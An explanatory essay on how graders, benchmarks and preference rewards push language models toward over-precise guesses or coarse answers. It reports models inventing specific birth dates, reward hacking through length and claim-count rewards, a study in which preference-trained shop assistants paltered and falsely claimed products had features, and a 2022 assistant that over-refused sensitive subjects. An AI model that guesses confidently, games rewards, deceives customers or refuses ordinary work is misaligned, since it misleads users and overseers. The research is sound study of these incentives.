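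People differ in how they apply this principle. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that less reflective people, as measured by a short reasoning test, took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that certainty was possible. A speaker can know a date of birth exactly, so even a reflective listener would have little reason to think better of someone for giving a coarse answer.

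Evidence is mixed on whether stating the uncertainty of an already measured fact reduces trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* compared people in several countries who read a statistic with or without a statement of its uncertainty. On average, a numerical statement lowered the message's rated trustworthiness by 0.15 points and a verbal one by 0.26, both small effects. An earlier series of experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, confirmed that readers noticed the uncertainty. According to Gaertig and Simmons's summary, those experiments found no loss of trust in sources that gave a numerical range.

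Listeners may also fail to penalise a coarse answer when it is given in words instead of numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, had members of the public describe probabilities to other people, and academic researchers describe findings to policymakers. When senders had an incentive to persuade, they were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and receivers were persuaded. Listeners can see how wide a range such as "50–300" is, but they can easily read more into a phrase like "a good chance" than the speaker committed to.

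### Does timing explain the difference?

Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can judge precision immediately but can judge accuracy only later, if at all. This could explain why some of the results conflict. Precise speakers should look better until the truth is known, and those who turn out to be wrong should then lose that advantage.

Under their formula, a listener who doesn't know the true value can't calculate the normalized error. If the listener assumes that speakers' errors are proportional to the width of their ranges, the expected normalized error is the same for every answer, so the listener compares only width and always prefers the narrowest answer. A listener who knows that the UN had 159 members would much prefer "120–140" to "130–132", though both are wrong. The two ranges miss by a similar distance, but their normalized errors are about 1.5 and 14.

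Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, ran the most direct test of timing, though they varied the adviser's confidence instead of the width of the answer. In their second study, 377 people guessed the weights of people in five photographs, with help from an adviser who gave a ten-pound range for each. Advisers were either 85% to 100% confident in the range or only 25% to 35% confident, and were either right every time or wrong every time. One group of participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, another never did, and a third could pay to find out. Participants then rated the adviser's credibility.

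| Feedback and accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback, adviser always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free feedback, adviser always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers higher, and accuracy did not affect ratings because participants could not detect it. On average, they moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's recommendation and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. With free feedback, confidence worked against advisers who were wrong, as it had in an earlier study with 184 people.

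Participants who could buy feedback did so only about 22% of the time. It cost one lottery ticket, and they could win at most two per photograph. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advice and 42% of the way towards unconfident advice. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Sounding sure therefore makes an answer more persuasive and discourages the listener from checking it.

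Timing can't be the whole explanation. Yaniv and Foster's respondents already knew that the UN had 159 members when they chose "140–150", so they could tell immediately that the answer was wrong. The buyers in Moore's market learned which advisers had been wrong and tended to avoid them, but their attraction to confidence was stronger. Sah and colleagues describe a similar result from Price and Stone (2004), whose participants rated more confident stock forecasters as better even when the forecasters' records didn't support that rating.

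Gaertig and Simmons's participants did not mark ranges down, even though they judged them before the games had finished, when an exact prediction should have had its greatest advantage. In three of their later studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants how the adviser's past predictions had turned out, but this did not change the effect of adding a range.

Two other factors explain most of these exceptions. A listener who sees that an answer is too wide to be useful will reject it whether or not it is true, as in the UN case. A listener who thinks nobody could know the exact answer will not expect one, as with the basketball scores. Timing matters most between these extremes, where a coarse answer would be somewhat useful but a more precise one seems possible. Even there, the evidence is partly indirect, because Sah and colleagues kept the width fixed at ten pounds and varied only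 how sure the adviser sounded.

### A rater who cannot check

Birth dates seem to fall in this middle region, and Yaniv and Foster's formula gives a rough prediction of how a rater would judge answers about them. The table below shows its predictions for four answers to "When was Einstein born?", with width measured in days and *α* kept at 0.74.

| Answer | Normalized error | 0.74 × ln(width) | *L* |
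|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1879 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| the nineteenth century | 0.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 19 May 1879 (wrong) | 66 | 0 | 66 |

A rater who knows the right date would rank the answers in this order. The figure of 66 is probably too harsh, because Dietvorst found that people care less about each further unit of error. Nobody has estimated *α* for questions like this one. But a rater who can't check the date can judge only by the third column. The correct date and the invented one then tie for first, followed by the year and then the century.

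If raters of language models behave like these listeners, their preferences should discourage vague answers such as "the nineteenth century", but also encourage a model to give an exact date when it knows only the year. This effect may be stronger when raters compare two responses side by side, since advisers in Moore's market became more precise only when they had rivals. Letting raters look facts up would help only if they did so, and Sah and colleagues' participants were least inclined to check the advisers who sounded most certain.

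## When a correctness reward pays for coarse answers

A rater who can't check a birth date may score an invented one as highly as the right one. A grader with an answer key can tell them apart, so a wrong date normally scores lower. But the key doesn't specify whether an answer that gives only the right year or century should count as correct, and graders differ widely on this.

### One date under five graders

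Suppose someone asks a model when a minor historical figure was born. The model's best guess at the day has a 20% chance of being right, its best guess at the year a 70% chance, and its best guess at the century a 98% chance. It can also say "I don't know". The table gives the expected score of each answer under five graders. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

| Answer | Only the full date counts | Any true answer counts | Only the full date counts, errors cost 1 | Any true answer counts, errors cost 1 | True but coarse answers earn 0, errors cost 1 |
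|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | **0.20** | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Year | 0 | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Century | 0 | **0.98** | −1.00 | **0.96** | −0.02 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |

If the grader accepts only the full date, the model should guess the day, even though it will be wrong four times out of five. An answer giving only the year or the century scores zero even when it is true. This grader encourages over-specific answers, the opposite of the predicted effect.

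If all true answers get the same reward, naming the century of an event gets at least as much reward on average as naming the day, because a day is never more likely to be right than the century that contains it.

Penalising errors doesn't remove this incentive. With a penalty of 1, an answer that is right with probability *p* scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which keeps the answers in the same order and doubles the century's lead over the day from 0.78 to 1.56. When only the full date counts as correct, the same penalty makes abstention the best choice, because guessing the day has a positive expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

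The last column shows a compromise in which a true but coarse answer scores 0, the same as an abstention. Giving the year can then only lose points, since it scores 0 if true and −1 if false. A model that maximised its score would say "I don't know" instead of giving the year.

The premise that the reward depends on truth and not on informativeness therefore holds only for graders that give coarse answers full credit. A grader could also give more credit for finer answers. For example, if it weighted each correct answer by Ellinger and Groh's informativeness scale, the year would score highest, at 0.38.

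Real models would score much higher by giving coarser answers if the grader accepted any true answer. Ellinger and Groh used such a grader on the birth and death dates of well-known people. For LFM2.5, a small model with 1.2 billion parameters, replacing its more precise dates with the centuries they implied raised accuracy from 14% to 87%. Cutting the answers of three larger models down to the year raised their accuracy from 38% to 75%, from 61% to 84% and from 50% to 83%.

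Developers have used at least one training reward that seems to work this way. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduces five methods of training models for factual accuracy. One of them, FAITH, counts an answer as correct if the reference answer contains it. If FAITH compares the text literally and the reference is "14 March 1879", then "1879" passes but "the nineteenth century" does not. The model in the example should then give the year.

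Another of the five, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for an error. An answer that is right with probability *p* scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so it beats abstention only if *p* is above two-thirds. If only the full date counted as correct, the model should abstain. If the year and the century also counted, answering with the year would score 1.10 on average, and answering with the century would score 1.94.

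### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The best-known argument about these incentives predicts that models will be too precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. It considers graders that score every response either 1 or 0 and always give abstentions 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because some answer has at least a small chance of earning 1 and so has an expected score above 0.

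Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable response that contains invented facts. They argue that models keep making things up partly because developers optimise them for tests like these.

They also observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn". In one demonstration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The prompt asked for a day and a month in numbers, so the model couldn't have named a season without breaking the format.

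The proof rules out abstention but doesn't establish which answer is best. A grader that gives only 1 or 0 could accept "Sometime in autumn". It might even accept "between January and December", which is certain to be true and would therefore be the best answer under that grader. Kalai and colleagues' argument and the argument for vagueness both depend on training finding the highest-scoring answers. They lead to opposite predictions because they involve different graders.

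*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that wrong answers tend to be more specific. The paper introduces a program that scores text from 0 to 100, with higher scores for coarser text, and applies it to the answers of six models on four benchmarks. Wrong answers averaged 66.0 and correct ones 69.6. This doesn't show that being more specific caused the errors, because the questions that models got wrong also had more specific reference answers, averaging 45.8 compared with 59.4 for the questions they got right.

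To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

In their view, a model would ideally give the most useful response that meets a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the model in the example would give the year. This is close to the satisficing rule that best described how the students in Goldsmith and colleagues' study answered.

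The proposed score wouldn't produce that behaviour if the grader accepted any true answer. At a threshold of 60%, an error loses 1.5 points, so giving the year scores 0.70 − 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.25 on average, while giving the century scores 0.95. The penalty discourages answers that are too risky, but the score doesn't favour the most useful of the safe ones.

### How benchmarks grade coarse answers

Developers want their models to do well on benchmarks. A benchmark score is not itself a training reward, but the same kind of grader can produce both.

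Older question-answering benchmarks usually compared answers with references at one level of detail, typically the most specific. Yona and colleagues cite human evaluations in which differences in level of detail accounted for about 10–15% of the disagreements between people and automatic text matching. Text matching often marked true but coarse answers wrong, so it encouraged precision, mostly as an unintended side effect.

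Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. It originally had separate scores for truth and informativeness, so a model that answered "I have no comment" to every question would have been rated perfectly truthful but completely uninformative. Researchers now often give each answer a single grade. Amatya and colleagues, for instance, graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

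Those three grades come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the questions and revised the grading model's instructions. Many questions state how precise the answer should be, such as "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" The paper also corrected reference dates that were more or less specific than the question required. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly describes questions that usually state or strongly imply the level of detail they need. Such wording leaves less doubt about whether a coarse answer is good enough.

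SimpleQA Verified gives no credit to an answer that is still too coarse. In one example from the grading instructions, a paper has 120,000 citations, and any answer between 118,000 and 122,000 is correct. "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted. The instructions don't cover a bare year in reply to a question about a full date. It might count as not attempted, like "more than 50k", or as incorrect, like "Malia" in reply to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

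The instructions do allow slightly coarse numbers. About 42% of the numerical questions that Haas and colleagues classified have a margin of roughly 1%, and another 6% have a margin of roughly 5%. For example, the answer to a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, but 2.1 million is within the accepted range. For 44% of the numerical questions, such as those about small counts, only the exact number is correct.

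*Thomson* (2026), a report on a model that its developers tested on SimpleQA Verified, describes abstention there as "neither free nor fatal". The main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right. If *C* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *A* the number of attempts, the formula simplifies to

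F1 = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*).

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score when *p* is more than half of the model's current F1. In Haas and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6%, so it should have guessed only when it was at least 28% sure. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 28.2% and should have guessed when it was at least 14% sure. In the birth-date example, the weaker model should guess the day and the stronger one should abstain. Neither would gain by giving only the year, even if the grader treated a correct year as not attempted.

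Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a fourth grade, "partial answer", for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail. If the correct heating value of a fuel is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so a partial answer earns the same as an abstention. If the grader gives a true year this grade, the incentives are those in the last column of the earlier table.

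However, the grader may not accept a coarse answer. One example in its instructions is a question about which version of a software library introduced a feature. The correct answer is "1.5.0", and the instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect because it is incomplete. A year given in reply to a question about a full date could also be marked incorrect. The instructions also discourage excess precision, since "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

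Partial credit of this kind can still encourage a model that never abstains to give less specific answers. Replacing a wrong day with a true year would raise its main score if the grader called the year partially correct. It would also lower the benchmark's hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model doesn't get fully right. Saying "I don't know" instead of giving the wrong day would improve both figures just as much.

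Even graders designed to detect vagueness can have unclear rules. *Cortex* (2026) instructs its grader to count an answer as not attempted if it is "too vague to make a factual claim", but as incorrect if it is "incomplete". "The 1870s" makes a factual claim, so the grader could reasonably call it incomplete, though it earns no credit under either label.

### What counting claims rewards

Long responses usually have no single reference answer, so graders split them into claims and check each one against evidence. If a response makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its claim precision is *S*/*T*. FLAME, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, ranks responses to factual prompts by claim precision during training.

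If the reward is precision alone, a response can get a perfect score by making one safe claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* instead uses *S*/(1 + *T*) in its training reward, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when a response makes no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also makes the score rise with the number of claims if precision stays the same.

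Researchers also use F1@*K*, which combines precision with a measure of recall, *S*/*K*, capped at 1. *K* is the number of supported claims needed for a full recall score. *K* is 20 in the table below, as it was for biographies in the work of Amatya and colleagues.

| Response | *S*/*T* | *S*/(1 + *T*) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precise claims, seven supported | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Five safe claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
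| Ten safe but coarse claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Ten precise claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Both *S*/(1 + *T*) and F1@20 favour ten safe claims over five, so they discourage brevity. But they give ten coarse claims the same score as ten precise ones if all are correct. A model that can give the details correctly therefore scores the same with or without them, and a model that is likely to get them wrong can raise its score by making its claims coarser.

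In the birth-date example, suppose the biography already contains nine claims that the evidence is certain to support, and the model is choosing what to write about the date of birth.

| What the biography says | Expected *S*/*T* | Expected *S*/(1 + *T*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the date | **1.000** | 0.900 |
| The day | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| The year | 0.970 | 0.882 |
| The century | 0.998 | **0.907** |

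The model does best by leaving the date out if the reward is plain precision, and by giving the century if the reward is *S*/(1 + *T*). Under the second reward, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the current score. As the score rises, a new claim has to be more likely to be supported, and making it coarser is one way to make it so.

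A bonus for detail also favors coarse answers if it only counts supported claims. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* can include a bonus proportional to log(1 + *S*), where *S* is the number of supported claims, although Amatya and colleagues report that the released configuration sets the bonus's weight to zero. Giving the century is more likely to add a supported claim than giving the day, so its expected bonus is higher.

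The same reward has a third part, in which a language model judges whether the response is relevant to the question. This could discourage padding, which is another way to add safe claims, but Amatya and colleagues found that the relevance judgment had little influence and that true but irrelevant claims raised the reward. Even a stricter judge might not discourage coarse claims, since the century of someone's birth is relevant to their biography.

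Errors by the grader may add to the incentive. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 claims that VeriScore, an automatic grader, had compared with web search results. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It marks a true claim as unsupported if the search doesn't find the evidence. Many pages give a person's year of birth but not the day, so this probably happens more often with precise claims. A model could then get a higher reward by giving only the year, even when it could have given the full date correctly.

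### Would training find the coarse answer?

Even if the century earns the most, the model has to produce it before the reward can reinforce it. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use, each answer in a group of attempts at the same question gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

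If a grader accepts any true answer and a group of eight answers contains seven wrong dates and the correct year, the year has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong date about −0.4. A single coarse answer can therefore start a shift towards coarseness, and its advantage is large because it is rare.

When only the full date counts, the same comparison works against coarse answers. A correct year scores the same as the wrong dates if no answer in the group gives the right date, and lower than the right date if one does. Wei and colleagues describe this process for abstentions, which almost disappeared when they trained a model with a reward that treated abstentions as errors.

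The more often the model gives coarse answers before training, the sooner the shift could start. If 5% of its answers to a question are coarse, about a third of groups of eight answers will contain at least one. At 1%, about 8% of groups will, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% will.

Coarse answers seem to be fairly rare. In Yona and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, only about 5% of answers were both correct and coarser than the reference. When a language model summarised what several sampled answers had in common, the share rose to 16% for the large version and 20% for the medium one. PaLM 2 often had coarser knowledge that its ordinary answers didn't express.

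The 5% figure is an average over many questions, with one answer to each. The model might occasionally give a coarse answer to any question, or it might often give coarse answers to a few questions and never to the rest. In the second case, most groups would contain no coarse answers to reinforce.

Inviting coarse answers doesn't always improve accuracy. Ellinger and Groh told four models to answer at a level of detail they were confident in, and to give a broader answer if they were unsure. Accuracy on dates stayed the same for the smallest model, rose by about 1 percentage point for the next two, and by 7 points for the largest. Their grader accepted coarse answers, so accuracy should have risen much more if the models had often switched to giving just the year or the century. But in Yona and colleagues' experiments, a similar instruction made PaLM 2 noticeably less specific.

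A low starting rate of coarse answers would slow the shift toward them but might not prevent it. Training on one question also changes how a model answers others, so coarse answers don't have to appear for every question. Developers can add coarse answers through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins. Sampling many answers to each question and counting the coarse ones would be a more direct test. Wei and colleagues already sampled 256 answers per question to find questions that a model never got right.

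The pressure should also weaken as answers become more reliable. Suppose a model has learned to give the year every time. If the year is right 70% of the time, only about 6% of groups of eight answers will be entirely correct, so a safer answer such as the century would usually have an advantage if it appeared. If the year is right 98% of the time, about 85% of groups will be entirely correct. In those groups, a correct century would earn the same reward as the other answers, so training would not favour it. A model that starts out giving full dates should therefore become much vaguer on questions it often gets wrong, but hardly any vaguer on those it reliably gets right.

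## What preference rewards favour

A grader that accepts any true answer favours "the nineteenth century" over a full date that might be wrong, but developers seldom train a chatbot on correctness alone. Most chatbots also learn from preference rewards, which should penalise the vaguer answer if raters prefer precision, as human listeners do.

Researchers have mostly measured how an answer's length, confidence and breadth affect its ratings, and none of these is the same as how specific the answer is. Some of the preferences they found work against vague answers, while others may encourage them.

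### Length and detail

A reward model has to compress everything that raters care about into one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that this compression best preserves features that are easy to detect, such as length. Longer responses are often more complete, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The language model can then raise its score more easily by writing longer responses than by gaining knowledge.

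FLAME (2024) uses this bias to explain why models often make more false claims after the training that turns them into assistants. It attributes part of the increase to supervised fine-tuning. Human-written example answers contain facts that the model never learned, so imitating them teaches it to state details it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning then adds to the problem because the reward favours longer and more detailed responses, and a model that has already stated the relevant facts it knows can add detail only by inventing it.

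On this account, preference training makes models too specific rather than vague. But a preference for longer answers is only loosely related to a preference for precise ones. "Einstein was born in the nineteenth century, a time of great change in Europe" is longer than "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" but much less informative.

Developers have also tried for several years to remove the length bias. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains the reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that does not, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning.

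In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how much length bias remains in five reward models. They collected correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and wrong answers, averaging 184. A language model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

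| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. The four newer models had the opposite bias, favouring shorter answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

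The padding added explanation without changing the answer, so these results don't show that newer reward models penalise precise facts. On a broader set of responses, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because longer responses contained more of what the user wanted.

Language models that act as judges also differ in the response length they prefer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges tested favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. But when the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

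Some developers ask human raters to make the same distinction. The rating guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, say that length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, but that raters should penalise answers too short to include important information. A rater following this rule would probably mark down an answer that gave only the century when the question asked for a full date of birth.

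Removing the length bias can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

*R* − *λn*/100,

where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of tokens in the response and *λ* sets the size of the length penalty. With *λ* at 8, each extra hundred tokens costs 8 points.

| | No penalty | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
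| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on free-form trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Preference training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. The penalised model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so it had probably not lost the underlying knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and which reward models already score low.

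### Words of doubt

The best-documented bias in this area is against hedged answers. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. They tested five reward models by opening some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged this way, the models were on average about 23 percentage points less likely to rank it above an unhedged wrong one.

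Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, often scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. It scored the hedged correct answer higher 27% of the time on maths questions and 46% of the time on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher at most 10% of the time on any of the four test sets.

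Model judges can reject a correct answer because it expresses doubt, even when they have the reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response to mark. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of correct responses in their plain form but only 48% when words of doubt were added. For the larger Llama-3-70B, acceptance fell only from 95% to 92%.

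Human judges in the same research marked answers on correctness and ignored expressions of doubt. By contrast, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models gave negative scores to statements containing such expressions, and interprets this as a sign that the human preference data disfavour uncertainty. Both findings could be right, because someone marking an answer as correct or incorrect can disregard "I'm not sure", while someone choosing the better of two responses may well prefer the one that sounds more certain. Gaertig and Simmons's participants rated advisers lower for saying "I'm not sure".

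Models trained on such ratings should rarely express doubt. In tests of 2023 models, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that only 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt. The share rose to 65% when the prompt asked for one, so the models were able to produce these markers.

A model can be careful either by hedging or by giving a coarser answer, so a penalty on hedging does not necessarily discourage vagueness. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 14 March 1879" contains words that a reward model penalises, while "1879" does not. If a correctness reward penalises errors and a preference reward penalises expressions of doubt, a model could satisfy both by stating a coarser claim with complete confidence. The penalty on hedging might then make coarse answers more common. These experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they changed only the words around the claim.

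### Broad answers to open questions

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing vagueness itself in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. One version covered the most relevant aspect in depth, and the other touched on many aspects in little detail. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that it "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", while the vague one is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

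Four reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time on average. Their rankings differed from the majority view of three human judges on more than half of the questions. Three commercial models used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did.

This is the most direct evidence that preference rewards can favour vagueness, but it has several weaknesses. A rate of 61% on 100 questions is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The human judges were the paper's own authors, who knew the field but also knew what they were testing. The most serious weakness is that the vague answers were broader as well as coarser, because GPT-4o was instructed to cover a wider range of topics. A reward model that favoured breadth would therefore have chosen the vague answer even if coarseness had no effect on its scores.

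The reward models also seem to have preferences that the ratings they learned from don't fully explain. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of responses, including vagueness, length and jargon. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a response that had more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

Overcorrection may partly explain why the four reward models favour vague answers. In 2024, OffsetBias described a "concreteness bias" in model judges, which gave too much credit to responses full of specific details such as numbers and citations. The paper introduced a collection of training examples to counter this and several other biases. All four reward models were trained on data that include this collection, so their preference for vague answers could have the same kind of origin as the newer models' bias against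 long ones.

Whatever the cause of reward models' preference for vague answers, developers can reduce it fairly easily. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 comparisons in which the losing response had been made vaguer, and the preference fell by about 30 percentage points.

### Coarse, noncommittal and misleading answers

A response can be vague in the everyday sense without making a coarse claim. Suppose a shop assistant knows a cordless vacuum runs for 20 minutes, and a customer asks how long the battery lasts. "Under an hour" is a coarse answer, because it is true and rules out some possibilities. "It could be enough for many homes" is noncommittal, because almost nothing would make it false. "It has our newest battery" might be true, but it misleads a customer who takes it to mean the battery lasts a long time.

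Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what preference training does to answers like the last two. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They divided it into four main categories:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive language with no real content.
- Weasel words avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
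- Paltering uses true statements to create a false impression.
- Unverified claims assert something confidently without evidence.

The trained models came from an earlier experiment by the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It simulated a shop in which an assistant could see the features of three products and the customer could see at most their prices. Instead of human raters, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It decided what to buy and then chose the better of two conversations, without learning whether the product had the required feature. The training data was about 10,000 of these comparisons. During training, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases got worse.

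*Machine Bullshit* used another model, o3-mini, to check responses for each category before and after this training. The responses came from new conversations in the same shop and from a second set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. The paper also estimated how much each category affected the customer's outcome, which was scored −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product.

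| Category | Increase in the shop | Increase in other scenarios | Effect on outcome before training | Effect on outcome after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

All four categories became more common. In the shop, paltering and unverified claims increased the most and caused nearly all the harm. After training, paltering lowered the customer's outcome by 0.89, close to the difference between buying nothing and buying something unsuitable. Weasel words no longer had a measurable effect.

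None of the categories covers only coarse claims. Unverified claims are closer to the opposite fault, since the assistant asserts more than it knows. Weasel words, as o3-mini's instructions define them, include "some" and "many", which make a claim coarser, as well as "might" and "could", which express doubt. People also found weasel words very hard to identify. When ten people judged each response, their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

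Liang and colleagues also set up conversations in which the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted. Before training, Llama-3-8B acknowledged the uncertainty in 62.3% of these conversations and said the product had the feature in 20.9%. After training, the shares were 9.7% and 84.5%. Even when the assistant had information that the feature was missing, it claimed the product had it in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8% before training.

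So the model mostly learned from the ratings to give definite good news. One of the paper's examples suggests how it could do this and also use more weasel words. A customer wants a television with HDR, a display feature that the product information doesn't mention. The original model says it doesn't have this information, while the trained model says that two of the televisions are "likely" to have HDR. The word "likely" replaces a statement that the information is missing, not a more precise answer, so the trained model's answer is no less specific than its information allows.

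Noncommittal answers may be more of a concern on controversial subjects. Liang and colleagues found weasel words in 36% to 83% of responses to questions about political opinions, depending on the model. Weasel words also became 9.8% more common on political questions after the shop training. But a model may have good reasons to stay neutral on a political question, and staying neutral is different from giving an imprecise answer to a factual question.

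### Evasive replies and written rules

Ratings for safety created an earlier and more obvious incentive to say little. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests because such replies were harmless. The model often refused to engage with sensitive subjects, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

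Later in 2022, Anthropic tried to correct this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model, rather than people, compared responses for harmlessness using a list of written principles. When people later compared the trained models, they were instructed to prefer a response that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The new assistant was much less evasive. The earlier evasions were closer to abstentions than to coarse answers, but they show that raters can reward uninformative replies when giving information seems risky.

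A more recent approach to safety does make some answers less specific. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced some refusals with "safe completions", in which the model may answer only at a high level if the details could be dangerous. It might explain the general principle behind a process but leave out the quantities. The model then gives less detail than it could for safety reasons, not because a vaguer answer is more likely to be true.

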